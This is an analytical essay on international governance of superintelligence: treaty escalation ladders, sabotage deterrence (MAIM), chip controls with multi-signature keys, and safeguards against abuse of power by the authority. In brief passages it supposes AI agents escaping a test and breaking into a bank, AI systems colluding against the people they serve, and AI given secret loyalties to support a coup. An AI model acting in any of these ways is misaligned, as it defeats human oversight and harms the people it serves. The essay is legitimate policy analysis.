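An *escalation ladder* is a planned order of responses, from mild to severe. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has roughly this ladder:

| Step | Who can take it | Could the United States or China block it if accused? |
|---|---|---|
| Demand an explanation | Any member state | No |
| Inspect a suspected site | Council | Yes |
| Rule that there was a violation, then require more monitoring or the surrender of chips, or call for sanctions | Council | Yes |
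| Restrict trade, assets or visas | Individual states | No |
| Act through the United Nations | Security Council | Yes |
| Sabotage the project, seize its chips or attack it | Any member state with credible evidence | No |

The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. That is fast for diplomacy, but a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could finish a banned training run in 28 hours, before the state had to acknowledge the complaint.

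The last step is an attack, which the draft calls a "Protective Action." It is a last resort, though in an emergency a state may skip the earlier steps. The attacking state must announce what it is targeting and when it will stop. It may not annex territory or use the attack to change a government. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews the attack afterwards.

Scher and colleagues spell this out because they think the threat of force is essential to the agreement, and that clear rules make the threat more effective and harder to abuse. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to a defensive military alliance between former rivals who face a common threat.

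The draft's precedents include the Stuxnet cyberattack that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, the bombing of Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. They show that states will use force to stop a weapons programme. But neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. It is hard to believe that China would keep a promise not to retaliate after American missiles had hit one of its data centres, or that the United States would keep such a promise after a Chinese strike.

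### Punishing a member that holds a veto

The Council cannot punish the United States or China without that country's consent. Suppose American intelligence finds what looks like a secret training site in China. China can veto the inspection, the ruling and the call for sanctions, as well as action in the Security Council. The United States can then only impose its own sanctions or attack. A dispute between these two countries is the one most likely to cause a major war, yet either country can block the steps most likely to settle it peacefully.

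The veto would also protect a reckless attacker. If the United States bombed the site and it turned out to be an ordinary data centre, the United States could veto a finding that the attack was unjustified. Either power could also protect its allies, as Russia did when it vetoed Security Council action over Syria's chemical weapons.

In 1946, Baruch proposed removing the veto over punishment. The Chemical Weapons Convention keeps the accuser and the accused out of the vote on whether to stop an inspection. Neither solution works well in a council of two, because if the accused cannot vote, the accuser is the only judge.

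It would be better to let a tribunal with judges from several countries decide whether a state had broken the treaty, and to write automatic penalties into the treaty. The tribunal could not force China or the United States to obey, but it could give other countries a credible finding and a clear date on which to stop selling chips to the violator. Great powers might still reject such a tribunal because it could rule against them.

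### Deterrence without a shared authority

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), a way for rival states to restrain one another without a council. If one state makes an aggressive bid to control superintelligence alone, the others sabotage its project. A state that expects sabotage should decide the bid isn't worth making.

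The rivals would begin with spying and warnings, then use cyberattacks to disrupt the project. If those failed, they might block its chip supply and finally fire missiles at its data centres or power plants. Hendrycks and colleagues expect something like this to happen by default, because no great power would let a rival become unbeatable. Sabotage is also feasible at present, because the largest data centres are hard to put underground and security at most AI companies is lax.

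The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering an attack. But a state practising MAIM tries to stop a rival's AI project before it succeeds, rather than threatening to retaliate afterwards. Sabotage can therefore deter even if nobody knows who did it.

To make this less dangerous, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain their escalation ladders in advance, share information about their projects, build data centres far from cities and avoid hardening them against attack. The clearest *red line*, an activity that would provoke sabotage, is AI research that AI systems do entirely by themselves, because it could turn a small lead into a huge one.

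### Whether the threat of sabotage would work

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney's review for the AI policy institute IAPS, reduces the case for MAIM to three claims: China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence, China would act to prevent this, and the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. If each claim had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true would be only 51 percent.

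The incentive has a more basic problem. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) point out in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state that stops voluntarily loses its programme, just as it would if rivals sabotaged it. That makes C close to zero in the formula above, so trying would be worthwhile at almost any chance of success.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a state which pressed on would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and its rivals could keep raising the pressure. They argue that this would slow the state down even if it never gave up, and might push it towards less risky methods. That is a reasonable answer if the rivals are willing to escalate, but then the deterrent depends on threatening something worse than sabotage.

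According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), as Hendrycks and Khoja summarise it, automated AI research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put this at months to years, and that states could agree on earlier red lines.

Rivals must also interpret what they observe correctly. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives the example of China buying large numbers of chips for a national cloud service, which the United States might mistake for a rush to build superintelligence. A state might also miss a real advance, because a better algorithm can make a rival's project far more capable without visibly changing its data centres. The efficiency of DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025.

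Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if real bids for dominance were rare. Suppose a rival makes a bid in 5 percent of years, and intelligence agencies detect 90 percent of the real bids but also raise an alarm in 10 percent of the other years. About two-thirds of their alarms would then be false. Arnold adds that each side might attack early because it expected the other to do so.

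Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. They are right that a frightened government might attack even if nobody had proposed MAIM. But governments that followed their advice would also prepare attacks and keep data centres exposed to them, which could make a false alarm more dangerous.

Sabotage may also get harder. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that stability requires each side to see enough of the other's work and be able to disrupt it, and that states could improve both abilities. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that deterrence will be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will keep making dangerous AI easier to build.

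### Deterrence by a coalition of states

A 2026 proposal would share the power to stop a project among many states. An international organisation would hold most of the chips used for frontier AI at a few monitored sites. If a country broke the rules, the organisation could restrict its access first to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to the chips. Heavier penalties would need larger majorities.

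The member states could separately vote to switch off the chips remotely, perhaps with only 30 percent of members in favor. In a coalition of forty, any twelve could shut down a dangerous project, and no single member could prevent it. This reverses the effect of the veto in MIRI's draft, since a small group could stop a project but not protect one. If the switches failed, a state with the means could still attack the sites, which would be far from cities.

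The scheme would begin with countries such as France and Britain, which have nuclear weapons but are unlikely to win an AI race. They would build a coalition, then warn the leading powers that developing AI beyond certain thresholds without cooperation would bring escalating responses. The scheme requires the United States to put its chips where others could switch them off, which is its obvious weakness. Until the United States did so, the coalition would have little to use against a much stronger country except trade restrictions and military threats.

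A related plan for middle powers starts with economic pressure. The plan would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its population. Each breach would trigger an agreed penalty, ranging from tighter export controls to complete economic isolation. The members would act together so that a superpower could not easily retaliate against just one of them. In extreme cases, they could claim a right to attack in self-defence.

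Such a coalition might change the minds of leaders who are unsure about superintelligence. It would have much less effect on leaders who expect to build it within two to five years, because they might accept a severe recession in return for lasting dominance. The United States could also press individual members to leave. The coalition's best chance is therefore to act early, before either superpower thinks it is close to winning.

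### The risk of war under each arrangement

All of these arrangements could still end in an attack on a nuclear power. They differ in what states can try before an attack and in who might start one.

| Arrangement | Peaceful steps against a great power | Most likely path to war |
|---|---|---|
| Race without restraints | Whatever diplomats can improvise | A rival attacks before it falls too far behind |
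| MIRI draft | Explanations, national sanctions, and inspections if the accused agrees | The accused vetoes an inspection and the accuser attacks |
| MAIM | Warnings, talks and any monitoring the rivals accept | One side misreads the other's project or warning |
| Coalition | Joint trade penalties and, if the great power joins, remote shutdown | A great power refuses to join and ignores the penalties |

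A coalition that includes the great powers has the widest range of peaceful options, but it also gives more governments a reason to prepare an attack. If each armed member independently had a 1 percent chance a year of attacking by mistake, the yearly chance of at least one mistaken attack would be about 2 percent with two armed members and almost 10 percent with ten.

MIRI's draft seems less likely to cause a war than MAIM, mainly because routine inspections and chip registers would prevent many false alarms. This advantage would shrink quickly in a serious dispute between the United States and China, because the vetoes would leave them with much the same choices as under MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that deterrence will lead rivals to accept verification, so the two approaches could become similar.

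Whether MAIM would be safer than an unrestricted race is less clear. *Against racing to AGI* finds that both MAIM and a race raise the risk of nuclear escalation, but cannot determine which raises it more. Iran has already attacked data centres, bombing Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 during its conflict with the United States. But those attacks were part of a wider war, so they are little evidence of whether the threat of sabotage would stop a superpower from building superintelligence.

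Some analysts at RAND would rely less on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) favours mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that, instead of trying to restrict AI progress, the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. This would give Washington less reason to attack first, but MAIM's supporters would object that a well-protected American project might frighten China into attacking. The strategy would also do nothing to stop a state from losing control of its own superintelligence.

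## Keeping the new authority from abusing its power

A body that can find 1,000 hidden AI chips anywhere in the world could also find a dissident newspaper's servers. If it can switch off a dangerous data centre within hours, it can also switch off the data centres of a country that has annoyed its strongest members. Weakening the body would make such abuse harder, but it would also make forbidden projects easier to hide. Its designers have to decide how much power the danger justifies and how to keep anyone from using that power for something else.

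### The vulnerable world argument

Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) examines a 2019 paper in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for a very strong authority. Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better governed. At present, states cannot reliably stop individuals from preparing illegal acts, and nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. Among billions of people, a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

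Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not eliminate those materials or keep the recipe secret forever, and punishment would not deter someone willing to die. Governments would therefore have to catch people before they finished a bomb. He concludes that stabilising such a world would take extremely effective *preventive policing* of individuals and strong global governance of states. In the most intense version of this policing he describes, everybody wears a tag that officials monitor.

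*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a critique on an online forum, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. That is surely true, but it may not help much. If one person in a million wanted to, that would be about 8,000 people, and one in a billion would be eight. Even eight might be too many if a weapon were as easy to make as Bostrom's imaginary bomb.

Bostrom does not say governments should build this system now. A reader's reply to *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay that attacks his remedy, quotes him as saying that the case for surveillance is only about as strong as the hypothesis is probable. Bostrom also discusses the harm surveillance could do.

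How much policing AI needs depends on how many people can build dangerous systems. As long as frontier training needs thousands of chips, an authority could monitor large data centres and leave ordinary people alone. If a home computer became powerful enough for this training, governments would be much closer to the world Bostrom imagines. So for now, the vulnerable world argument supports strong controls on a few hundred companies and governments, but not monitoring everybody.

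### The tyranny objection and MIRI's reply

*Defend Against Physical Threats*, a book chapter from the Foresight Institute, an American technology non-profit, argues that a world government strong enough to stop every rogue individual would probably lead to disaster. Some of the people in that government might be as malicious as those it was supposed to stop. The more power it had, the harder people would compete to run it, and the less likely the winners would be to have good intentions. Even good leaders could be blackmailed. A country that expected such a government to form might also attack first to prevent it.

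These are good arguments against an authority with its own army and police. They are weaker against an office that counts chips and publishes the results, because such an office would have little power to oppress anyone. Most of the AI proposals fall between the two. MIRI's draft treaty, for example, would not create a world army, but it would give officials power over chips, training runs and researchers.

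The MIRI team replies here, as it does for its research restrictions, that a handful of people in control of superintelligence would be worse for freedom. But that would happen only if somebody built a superintelligence, kept control of it, and used it to dominate everyone else. If the chances of these steps, each given the ones before it, are 50, 30 and 20 percent, the chance of a lasting tyranny is 3 percent. A treaty would then be better for freedom only if it brought the total risk of such a tyranny below 3 percent.

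Scher and his colleagues doubt that developers will keep control. If the chance that they will were only 5 percent, the risk of this kind of tyranny would fall to 0.5 percent. Their pessimism therefore weakens their reply about tyranny, though it greatly strengthens their main argument that uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone. Someone who shares their pessimism might accept some risk of tyranny to avoid extinction, but that is a different argument from saying the treaty would make people freer.

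The treaty would also only postpone the danger unless governments used the time well. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have a years-long record of solving control problems, experts agree that the methods work, and a globally monitored project is ready to proceed cautiously. World leaders might add a condition about concentrated power. These conditions are sensible but vague. Because the United States and China must both approve amendments, either could keep the restrictions in place after they stopped being useful.

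So the reply gives a reason to prefer a treaty to an unrestricted race if superintelligence is close and controllable, but no reason to accept a treaty with weak safeguards when stronger ones are available. Scher and colleagues mention multilateral control, narrow powers and transparency, but say little about how these would work.

### Separate bodies and courts

Separation of powers keeps one group from running a whole case against a rival, but only if the separate bodies are independent. Suppose an abusive order needs the support of a council, an inspectorate and a tribunal, and a hostile government has a 20 percent chance of capturing each. If these chances are independent, the government has a 0.8 percent chance of capturing all three. If the council appoints the members of the other two, capturing the council may be enough, in which case the chance is 20 percent.

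MIRI's draft is close to the second case because so much depends on its Council. A safer design would have different groups of states choose the inspectors and the judges, give judges long, non-renewable terms, and fix the tribunal's budget several years ahead. None of this would help if one alliance dominated all the groups.

Individuals and companies need the right to bring cases to the court themselves, because their governments may have no reason to defend them. Suppose an official bars a Kenyan computer scientist from publishing because her work criticises the authority, and justifies the ban by calling the work restricted research. Kenya's government may not want a quarrel with Washington or Beijing over one scientist. If the court heard cases only from states, she would have no remedy. The European Court of Human Rights already hears complaints from individuals against governments.

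A court can fail because it hears only one side. The American court that reviews secret surveillance approved almost all of the National Security Agency's requests, and Foresight Institute calls such checks window-dressing. The approval rate alone doesn't prove this, since an agency might bring only strong cases. But judges who hear no opposing lawyer and cannot publish the evidence will struggle to tell a strong case from a weak one. An AI court would face the same problem because much of the evidence would be secret. Lawyers with security clearance could argue for the accused, but the accused would have to trust someone who could not tell them everything.

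Courts are also slow. A training run might finish before a judge had reviewed the case, so inspectors would need the power to stop it immediately and justify the decision to a court afterward. Orders against a person's speech or job are rarely so urgent, so the authority could be required to get the court's permission first.

### Narrow mandates and expiry dates

An authority created to prevent superintelligence could gradually take on other work, and a narrow mandate is meant to stop that. Its founders could limit the authority to large clusters of AI chips and training runs, and forbid it to use what it learns for tax, immigration or political policing. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, recommend that states write such protections into national laws or constitutions and keep enforcement devices out of personal phones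 and computers.

The authority could most easily abuse its power through the definition of danger. An official allowed to stop "AI that threatens international security" could apply those words to a chatbot that helps protesters organise. A compute threshold is harder to reinterpret because it is a number, but it is a cruder measure of danger, so the authority will sometimes need to use its judgment and could abuse that discretion.

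Expiry dates are meant to stop powers from outlasting their purpose. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) warns that when governments keep emergency AI systems after a crisis, exceptional powers become routine. It proposes *sunset clauses*, under which a power ends on a set date unless legislators renew it.

Members may come to renew powers out of habit. If an unnecessary power has a 90 percent chance of being renewed at each five-yearly vote, it has a 66 percent chance of surviving four votes. Requiring a larger majority each time would make its survival less likely.

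Letting the whole treaty expire on one date would be unwise, because a state that wanted superintelligence could prepare and wait for that day. The powers that most threaten people, such as interviewing researchers and restricting publication, should have short time limits, and the chip register should have a longer one. If members failed to renew the interviews, the authority would lose some ability to detect secret research, but it would still know where the large computers were.

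### Inspectors from rival states

Letting rival countries inspect the same sites makes it harder to invent a violation or hide one. If American inspectors announced that a Chinese hospital was hiding an illegal training cluster, Chinese inspectors and a team from other countries could go there and check the same serial numbers, so the world would not have to rely on the Americans' word. MIRI's draft already provides for separate American and Chinese audits.

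Inspection by rivals works only while they want to expose each other. The United States and China might each overlook the other's small violations and enforce the rules strictly against everyone else. A Brazilian laboratory would then face two sets of inspectors with the same interest in keeping Brazil behind. Inspectors from countries without frontier AI could reduce this danger if they had equal access and the right to publish their findings, though both great powers would have some reason to keep them out.

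### Chips that need several signatures

Researchers have also proposed building some of the checks into the chips. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe a system they call flexHEG. It would work like this:

1. A manufacturer seals each AI chip, or a group of them, in a tamper-proof case with a small *guarantee processor*. This processor sees the data and instructions that pass in and out.
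2. The processor enforces a set of rules. It might, for example, refuse to continue a training run above some threshold until the model has passed a safety test.
3. To change the rules, governments sign an update with secret cryptographic keys. The processor rejects any update that lacks the required signatures.
4. Each update expires, perhaps after three months. If the owner has not installed a new one by then, the chip locks.
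5. If somebody opens the case, the device erases its own secret keys, and it can also destroy the chip.

This would prevent one government from rewriting everyone's rules or suddenly exempting its own chips. The system could also check a claim, such as how much computation a company used, without revealing the code or the exact amount.

A government might still fear that whoever made the guarantee processor had hidden a way to control it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each build a processor to the same specification, and the chip would run only if both processors gave the same result. Inspectors would also take finished devices apart. If they tested one device in every thousand, and an attacker had slipped 1,000 compromised devices into the supply, they would have a 63 percent chance of testing at least one of them.

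States cannot yet rely on the system. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes flexHEGs as conceptual. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to compromise on security. Some rules may also be impossible to check inside a chip because they depend on what people do with the results. The same calculation might help a company design a medicine or a terrorist design a poison.

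A system that only checks claims would be harder to abuse, because it could not stop anyone's work. Users would know what they were proving and could refuse to prove it. But a state that refused could keep training AI models, and others would have to respond by ordinary means.

### Three signatures out of five

Suppose the United States, China, India, Britain and Japan each hold one key, and the chips accept a new rule when any three of them sign. Three states would have to collude to impose an abusive rule. Blocking a necessary rule would also take three states, because if only two refused, the other three could still sign.

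In general, if k of n states must sign, then k can misuse the system and n − k + 1 can block a change. Raising k makes abuse harder and paralysis easier:

| Signatures needed out of five | States needed to impose an abusive rule | States needed to block a good rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

Requiring three states to agree makes abuse unlikely only if the states decide separately. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of supporting an abuse, the chance that at least three would support it would be about 0.9 percent. But the United States, Britain and Japan are allies. If they always signed together, the chance would be 10 percent, and they could pass a rule that slowed a type of chip used mainly in China. China would foresee this and demand a veto. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto, which would let a single state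 block any change.

A veto over updates could also help a state that secretly breaks the controls on its own chips. That state could block any loosening of the limits on everyone else's chips and remain the only one free to race. Under the three-of-five rule, the other four could lift the limits without its consent, though by then they might be too far behind.

Expiring updates create a second, much worse way to paralyse the system. If extending the current rules also took three signatures, any three states could refuse to sign anything and lock all the chips within three months. They could threaten this to win an unrelated dispute. Letting a single state extend the rules would remove the threat, because all five would then have to refuse. But a state could then publicly agree to a stricter limit, secretly extend the old one, and keep using it in its own data centres. If an extension took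 two signatures, two states could cheat this way and four could lock the chips.

Aarne and Petrie suggest ways to soften this trade-off. The chips could report which rules they were using, and each government's key could sit in a sealed device that numbered every signature, so that a state could not secretly sign two conflicting versions. A locked chip could also fall back on a *baseline ruleset*, which would always allow small computations and models the states had already approved as safe. Hospitals could keep using their AI during a political dispute while frontier training stopped. The baseline would work rather like a bill of rights, but it would be hard to build into early versions.

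The number of signatures required should probably depend on the power being used. Three of five seems reasonable for a new training limit. For switching off one user's chips, a better rule would let the user keep working with a licence from any one of the five members. All five would then have to refuse a licence before a university or a newspaper could be cut off, but one friendly government could also protect a dangerous user. Members could reduce that risk by requiring two licences for very large clusters.

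None of these rules provides a way to check whether a government signed freely. A spy who stole three governments' keys could change the rules without their consent.

### What "provably beneficial" surveillance would have to prove

Nielsen asks whether people could design surveillance that makes them freer. He calls his goal *provably beneficial surveillance*. "Beneficial" means the system detects and suppresses catastrophic dangers while guaranteeing freedom of action, many kinds of privacy, and the ability to pursue most science and technology. "Provably" means very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where possible and strong practical safeguards elsewhere.

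Nielsen finds some hope in the poor design of existing surveillance, because it leaves obvious improvements to try. Most systems have little outside oversight, rarely split the work among people with different motives, and often face no competition. In 2023 he posed as an open question whether a surveillance system could be designed to resist abuse. By 2026 he had concluded that this is not possible with current understanding, though he saw promising pieces. For example, companies that make DNA to order could use *homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, to check an order for dangerous sequences without reading the customer's design. Nuclear inspectors could use a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, to confirm that a warhead is real without learning how it works.

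For AI chips, a proof of this kind would have to cover at least four claims:

- The system raises an alarm when somebody starts a forbidden training run.
- It reveals nothing about permitted work.
- Nobody can secretly change what sets off the alarm.
- The people who receive an alarm can use it only for its stated purpose.

Cryptography could help a great deal to protect privacy and guard against secret changes. It is much less help with detection, because if somebody swaps a power meter or feeds the processor a fake record, even a perfect calculation will give a false answer, and the cryptography will not reveal the tampering. It is harder still to prove how people will behave after an alarm, which would depend on courts and penalties.

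Outsiders also have difficulty checking whether the system protects privacy. Foresight Institute points out that the system must hide the information it collects, so outsiders cannot simply look inside for leaks. An official who secretly copies a file may leave no sign that others can see, whereas an illegal attack is visible.

Even a tiny error rate would matter if the system covered everyone. If it wrongly exposed 0.01 percent of those it monitored each year, there would be two false alarms among 20,000 data centres, which a court could examine properly, but 800,000 among eight billion people. Nielsen's idea is therefore much more plausible for a limited number of large computers than for Bostrom's monitored population.

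Politicians also have to want the safer system. William Binney, a senior official at the National Security Agency, developed a surveillance prototype called ThinThread that encrypted data about individuals. Analysts could decrypt it only if a judge found probable cause to link the person to a serious crime. The agency cancelled ThinThread shortly before the attacks of September 2001 and eventually used a similar system without those protections.

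### Many watchers and many AI systems

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, would avoid having a central authority. They compare three ways to monitor dangerous technology. First, governments could watch the public, which tends to lead to abuse. Second, the public could watch governments just as closely, which would limit abuse but destroy privacy. Third, an automated network could keep its observations hidden from people unless it detected something on an agreed list.

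They prefer the automated network, divided among many parties whose systems would monitor one another. If one part attacked someone, the rest would act together to stop it. The designers would publish how it worked, and all the states would switch it on at the same time, so that nobody had to trust one institution to stay honest.

The proposal mainly addresses future weapons made with molecular precision. For AI, Peterson and colleagues want many advanced systems that serve different people and keep one another in check. They think trying to give a single all-powerful AI the right goals repeats an old mistake in political thought, that of looking for the perfect ruler instead of limiting what any ruler could do. They argue that if the first developers can control their system well enough to choose its goals, those developers can also spread the technology to others and keep the system from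 taking over the world alone.

That argument shows that governments could share power, but not that they would want to. To do so, a government that reached superintelligence six months before its rivals would have to give up the greatest military advantage in history. Peterson and colleagues accept that superintelligence is more likely to arrive suddenly than gradually, and a sudden arrival would make this problem worse. The balance could also fail if several AI systems cooperated against the people they were supposed to serve.

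The network has the same difficulty at the start. As soon as one side knows how to build it, the other may fear a version that serves only its maker, and attack first. Peterson and colleagues say they have no simple answer. Duettmann and Miller's institute later admitted it feared that the defensive network might itself become a permanent military takeover.

The design is also less decentralised than it sounds. Peterson and colleagues say the finished network would have an effective monopoly of force, which is a central feature of a world state. Like Deudney's union of states that restrain one another, the network would have no single ruler, but its enforcer would be far stronger than he wants. Its open design and mutual monitoring are worth copying in a treaty, even if nobody can safely build the rest.

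### Dividing power inside countries

All of these safeguards treat a state as a single actor, but power within a state may be shared or concentrated. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose a federal division of power among the people, the state, companies and AI systems. They include AI systems because some now make decisions that human institutions used to make, so a plan that checks only governments and companies leaves some power unchecked. They don't claim that AI is conscious or should have legal rights.

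Under their plan, local communities could refuse to let an AI system operate in their area, and people could override AI systems in high-stakes decisions. Public, private and open-source developers would compete, and AI systems would lose their decision-making authority unless someone renewed it. Independent central bodies could demand documents and punish violations. The law would bar AI from some decisions, such as criminal sentences and asylum claims. The public would also have its own AI, so that it did not depend completely on companies.

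Software used by the British welfare system wrongly flagged about 200,000 legitimate benefit claims as possible fraud. Claimants had no meaningful way to challenge the flags because staff relied on results they could not explain. An international authority could face the same problem, since it would probably use AI to sort millions of chip records. If the software repeatedly flagged Indian universities, a human inspector would need the power and the technical knowledge to overrule it.

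The plan assumes a liberal democracy with independent courts and a market economy, so it cannot serve as a treaty with China. Local vetoes would do little about superintelligence, because a town that banned a system would still be exposed to one trained elsewhere. Calling AI a separate actor could also give officials a way to avoid blame. Still, the plan addresses a real gap, because an international treaty cannot be much more trustworthy than the governments that control it.

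Forethought's 2025 work on AI-enabled coups suggests that even established democracies need to strengthen their safeguards. Seizing power today requires the help of many soldiers, officials and engineers, who can stop a coup if enough of them refuse. If AI systems can do their jobs, a coup requires far fewer people. Forethought describes three dangers: leaders could deploy AI that is openly loyal to them instead of to the law, developers could give AI systems secret loyalties, and a small group could have sole access to systems that are exceptionally good at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

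Foresight Institute makes a similar point about robots that enforce the law. After the Nuremberg trials, people came to accept that a soldier must refuse a clearly illegal order. A robot will carry out such an order unless its designers build in a safeguard, and robots without the safeguard are quicker to deploy.

Forethought's remedies include training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, letting independent experts check the systems for secret loyalties, and giving more than one part of government access to the most capable systems. Its argument is a forecast rather than a record of past coups, and nobody knows how well auditors could find a loyalty that a skilled developer had hidden. But the argument points to a weakness in every international safeguard, because a president who took control of the courts, the legislature and the national AI systems would also control the country's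 inspectors, its seat on the council and its signing key.

States could reduce this risk by also dividing each country's key among its own institutions. Suppose each of the five countries in the earlier example could sign only if at least two of three institutions agreed: its executive, its legislature and its highest court. Passing an abusive rule would then require the agreement of six institutions in three countries, instead of three leaders. Blocking a good rule would also take six institutions. Decisions would be slower, and the division would offer little protection in a country where one party controls all three institutions.

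## What governments had set up by late 2026

Most of these safeguards have nothing to restrain yet, because governments have not created an international authority with much power over AI. By early December 2026 they had founded several bodies to discuss AI, but none of the worldwide ones is known to have the power to limit training, inspect a data centre or punish a violation. The European Union and the United States can force AI companies to act, but each does so under its own law, and China has not promised restraint in return.

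### The United Nations and the AI summits

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes how both began.

The panel has 40 members from all five UN regions. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa are its co-chairs. Its first report found that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent. It also found that AI agents' capacity for software tasks doubles every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lag behind.

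The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought advice would politicise the evidence. That is a reasonable choice for a scientific body. The UN now has something like the scientific commission that Cass-Beggs and colleagues proposed, but no council to decide how much risk to accept.

The Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with all 193 UN member states invited, along with companies, researchers and campaigners. It is a forum for discussion and cannot bind anyone. Before the meeting, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments ranked *capacity-building* first, meaning help for countries that lack the skills and computers to use AI, while most other groups ranked safety first. So many governments would probably have asked for more AI even without the rivalry between the great powers.

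The second session will be in New York in May 2027, ten months after the first. If the panel's growth estimate holds, AI agents will by then be able to handle software tasks between 2.7 and 5.7 times as large as they could at the time of the first session. The panel has a three-year mandate, but the General Assembly has not yet provided for a third session of the forum it reports to, so the panel could outlast the forum.

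A separate series of AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and has since moved to Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Governments have named hosts through 2028. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) find that more countries now take part, but the series still has no permanent staff and each host sets its own agenda. If one host secures a promise on safety testing and the next focuses on investment, nobody is responsible for checking whether governments kept the promise. Velasco and colleagues recommend a permanent secretariat and separate technical meetings on frontier AI. These changes would make the summits more useful, but the declarations would still be voluntary.

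### A Chinese-led organisation and an American-led group

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed an agreement to create it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The founders include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Brazil and Serbia, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. By November, WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to the Chinese business news report *China First to Ratify* (Yicai, 2026). The Russian government accepted the agreement soon afterwards (Sputnik, *Russian Government Approves Agreement*, 2026).

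WAICO rests on a treaty, which gives it a firmer legal basis than the summits or the UN Dialogue. But a treaty can create an organisation without giving it any power over its members. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental organisation that will promote cooperation and "global governance" of AI. That official summary doesn't mention voting rules, inspections or penalties. In November the ministry's spokesman said that WAICO would concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity-building for developing countries. A government could therefore join to get help with training engineers without agreeing to limit anything.

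The United States leads a group called Pax Silica, founded in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration on secure supply chains for computer chips, AI and rare earths. Ten more partners joined in June 2026, including Germany, the Netherlands and the European Union, bringing the total to 24. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. According to Tanner and colleagues, the United States and 34 other countries also signed a joint statement in favour of AI growth at the June summit.

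Pax Silica is interesting mainly for its membership. With the Netherlands as a member and Taiwan as a supporter, a group like this could enforce the kind of chip embargo that O'Keefe imagined in *Chips for Peace*. It currently has no AI restrictions to enforce. It plans to fund a platform that records where chips and minerals come from, starting with a pilot at Panama's ports. The platform is meant to speed up shipments, but auditors looking for undeclared chips would want much the same records.

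The two groups do not divide the world neatly. Kazakhstan has joined both.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Talks between the United States and China matter more than the size of either group. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly identical. The American text uses the name "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but only because President Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence". The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

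Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that none of this was a formal agreement on AI. An incident channel could still prevent a disaster. If an AI agent escaped from a test at an American company and broke into a Chinese bank, a warning within an hour might keep Beijing from treating the break-in as an American attack. But the channel would depend on China believing the explanation, and it would not stop either country from building a more capable agent.

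On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the dialogue would also include sharing methods for testing AI models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is close to the first steps of the gradual path that MIRI's team described.

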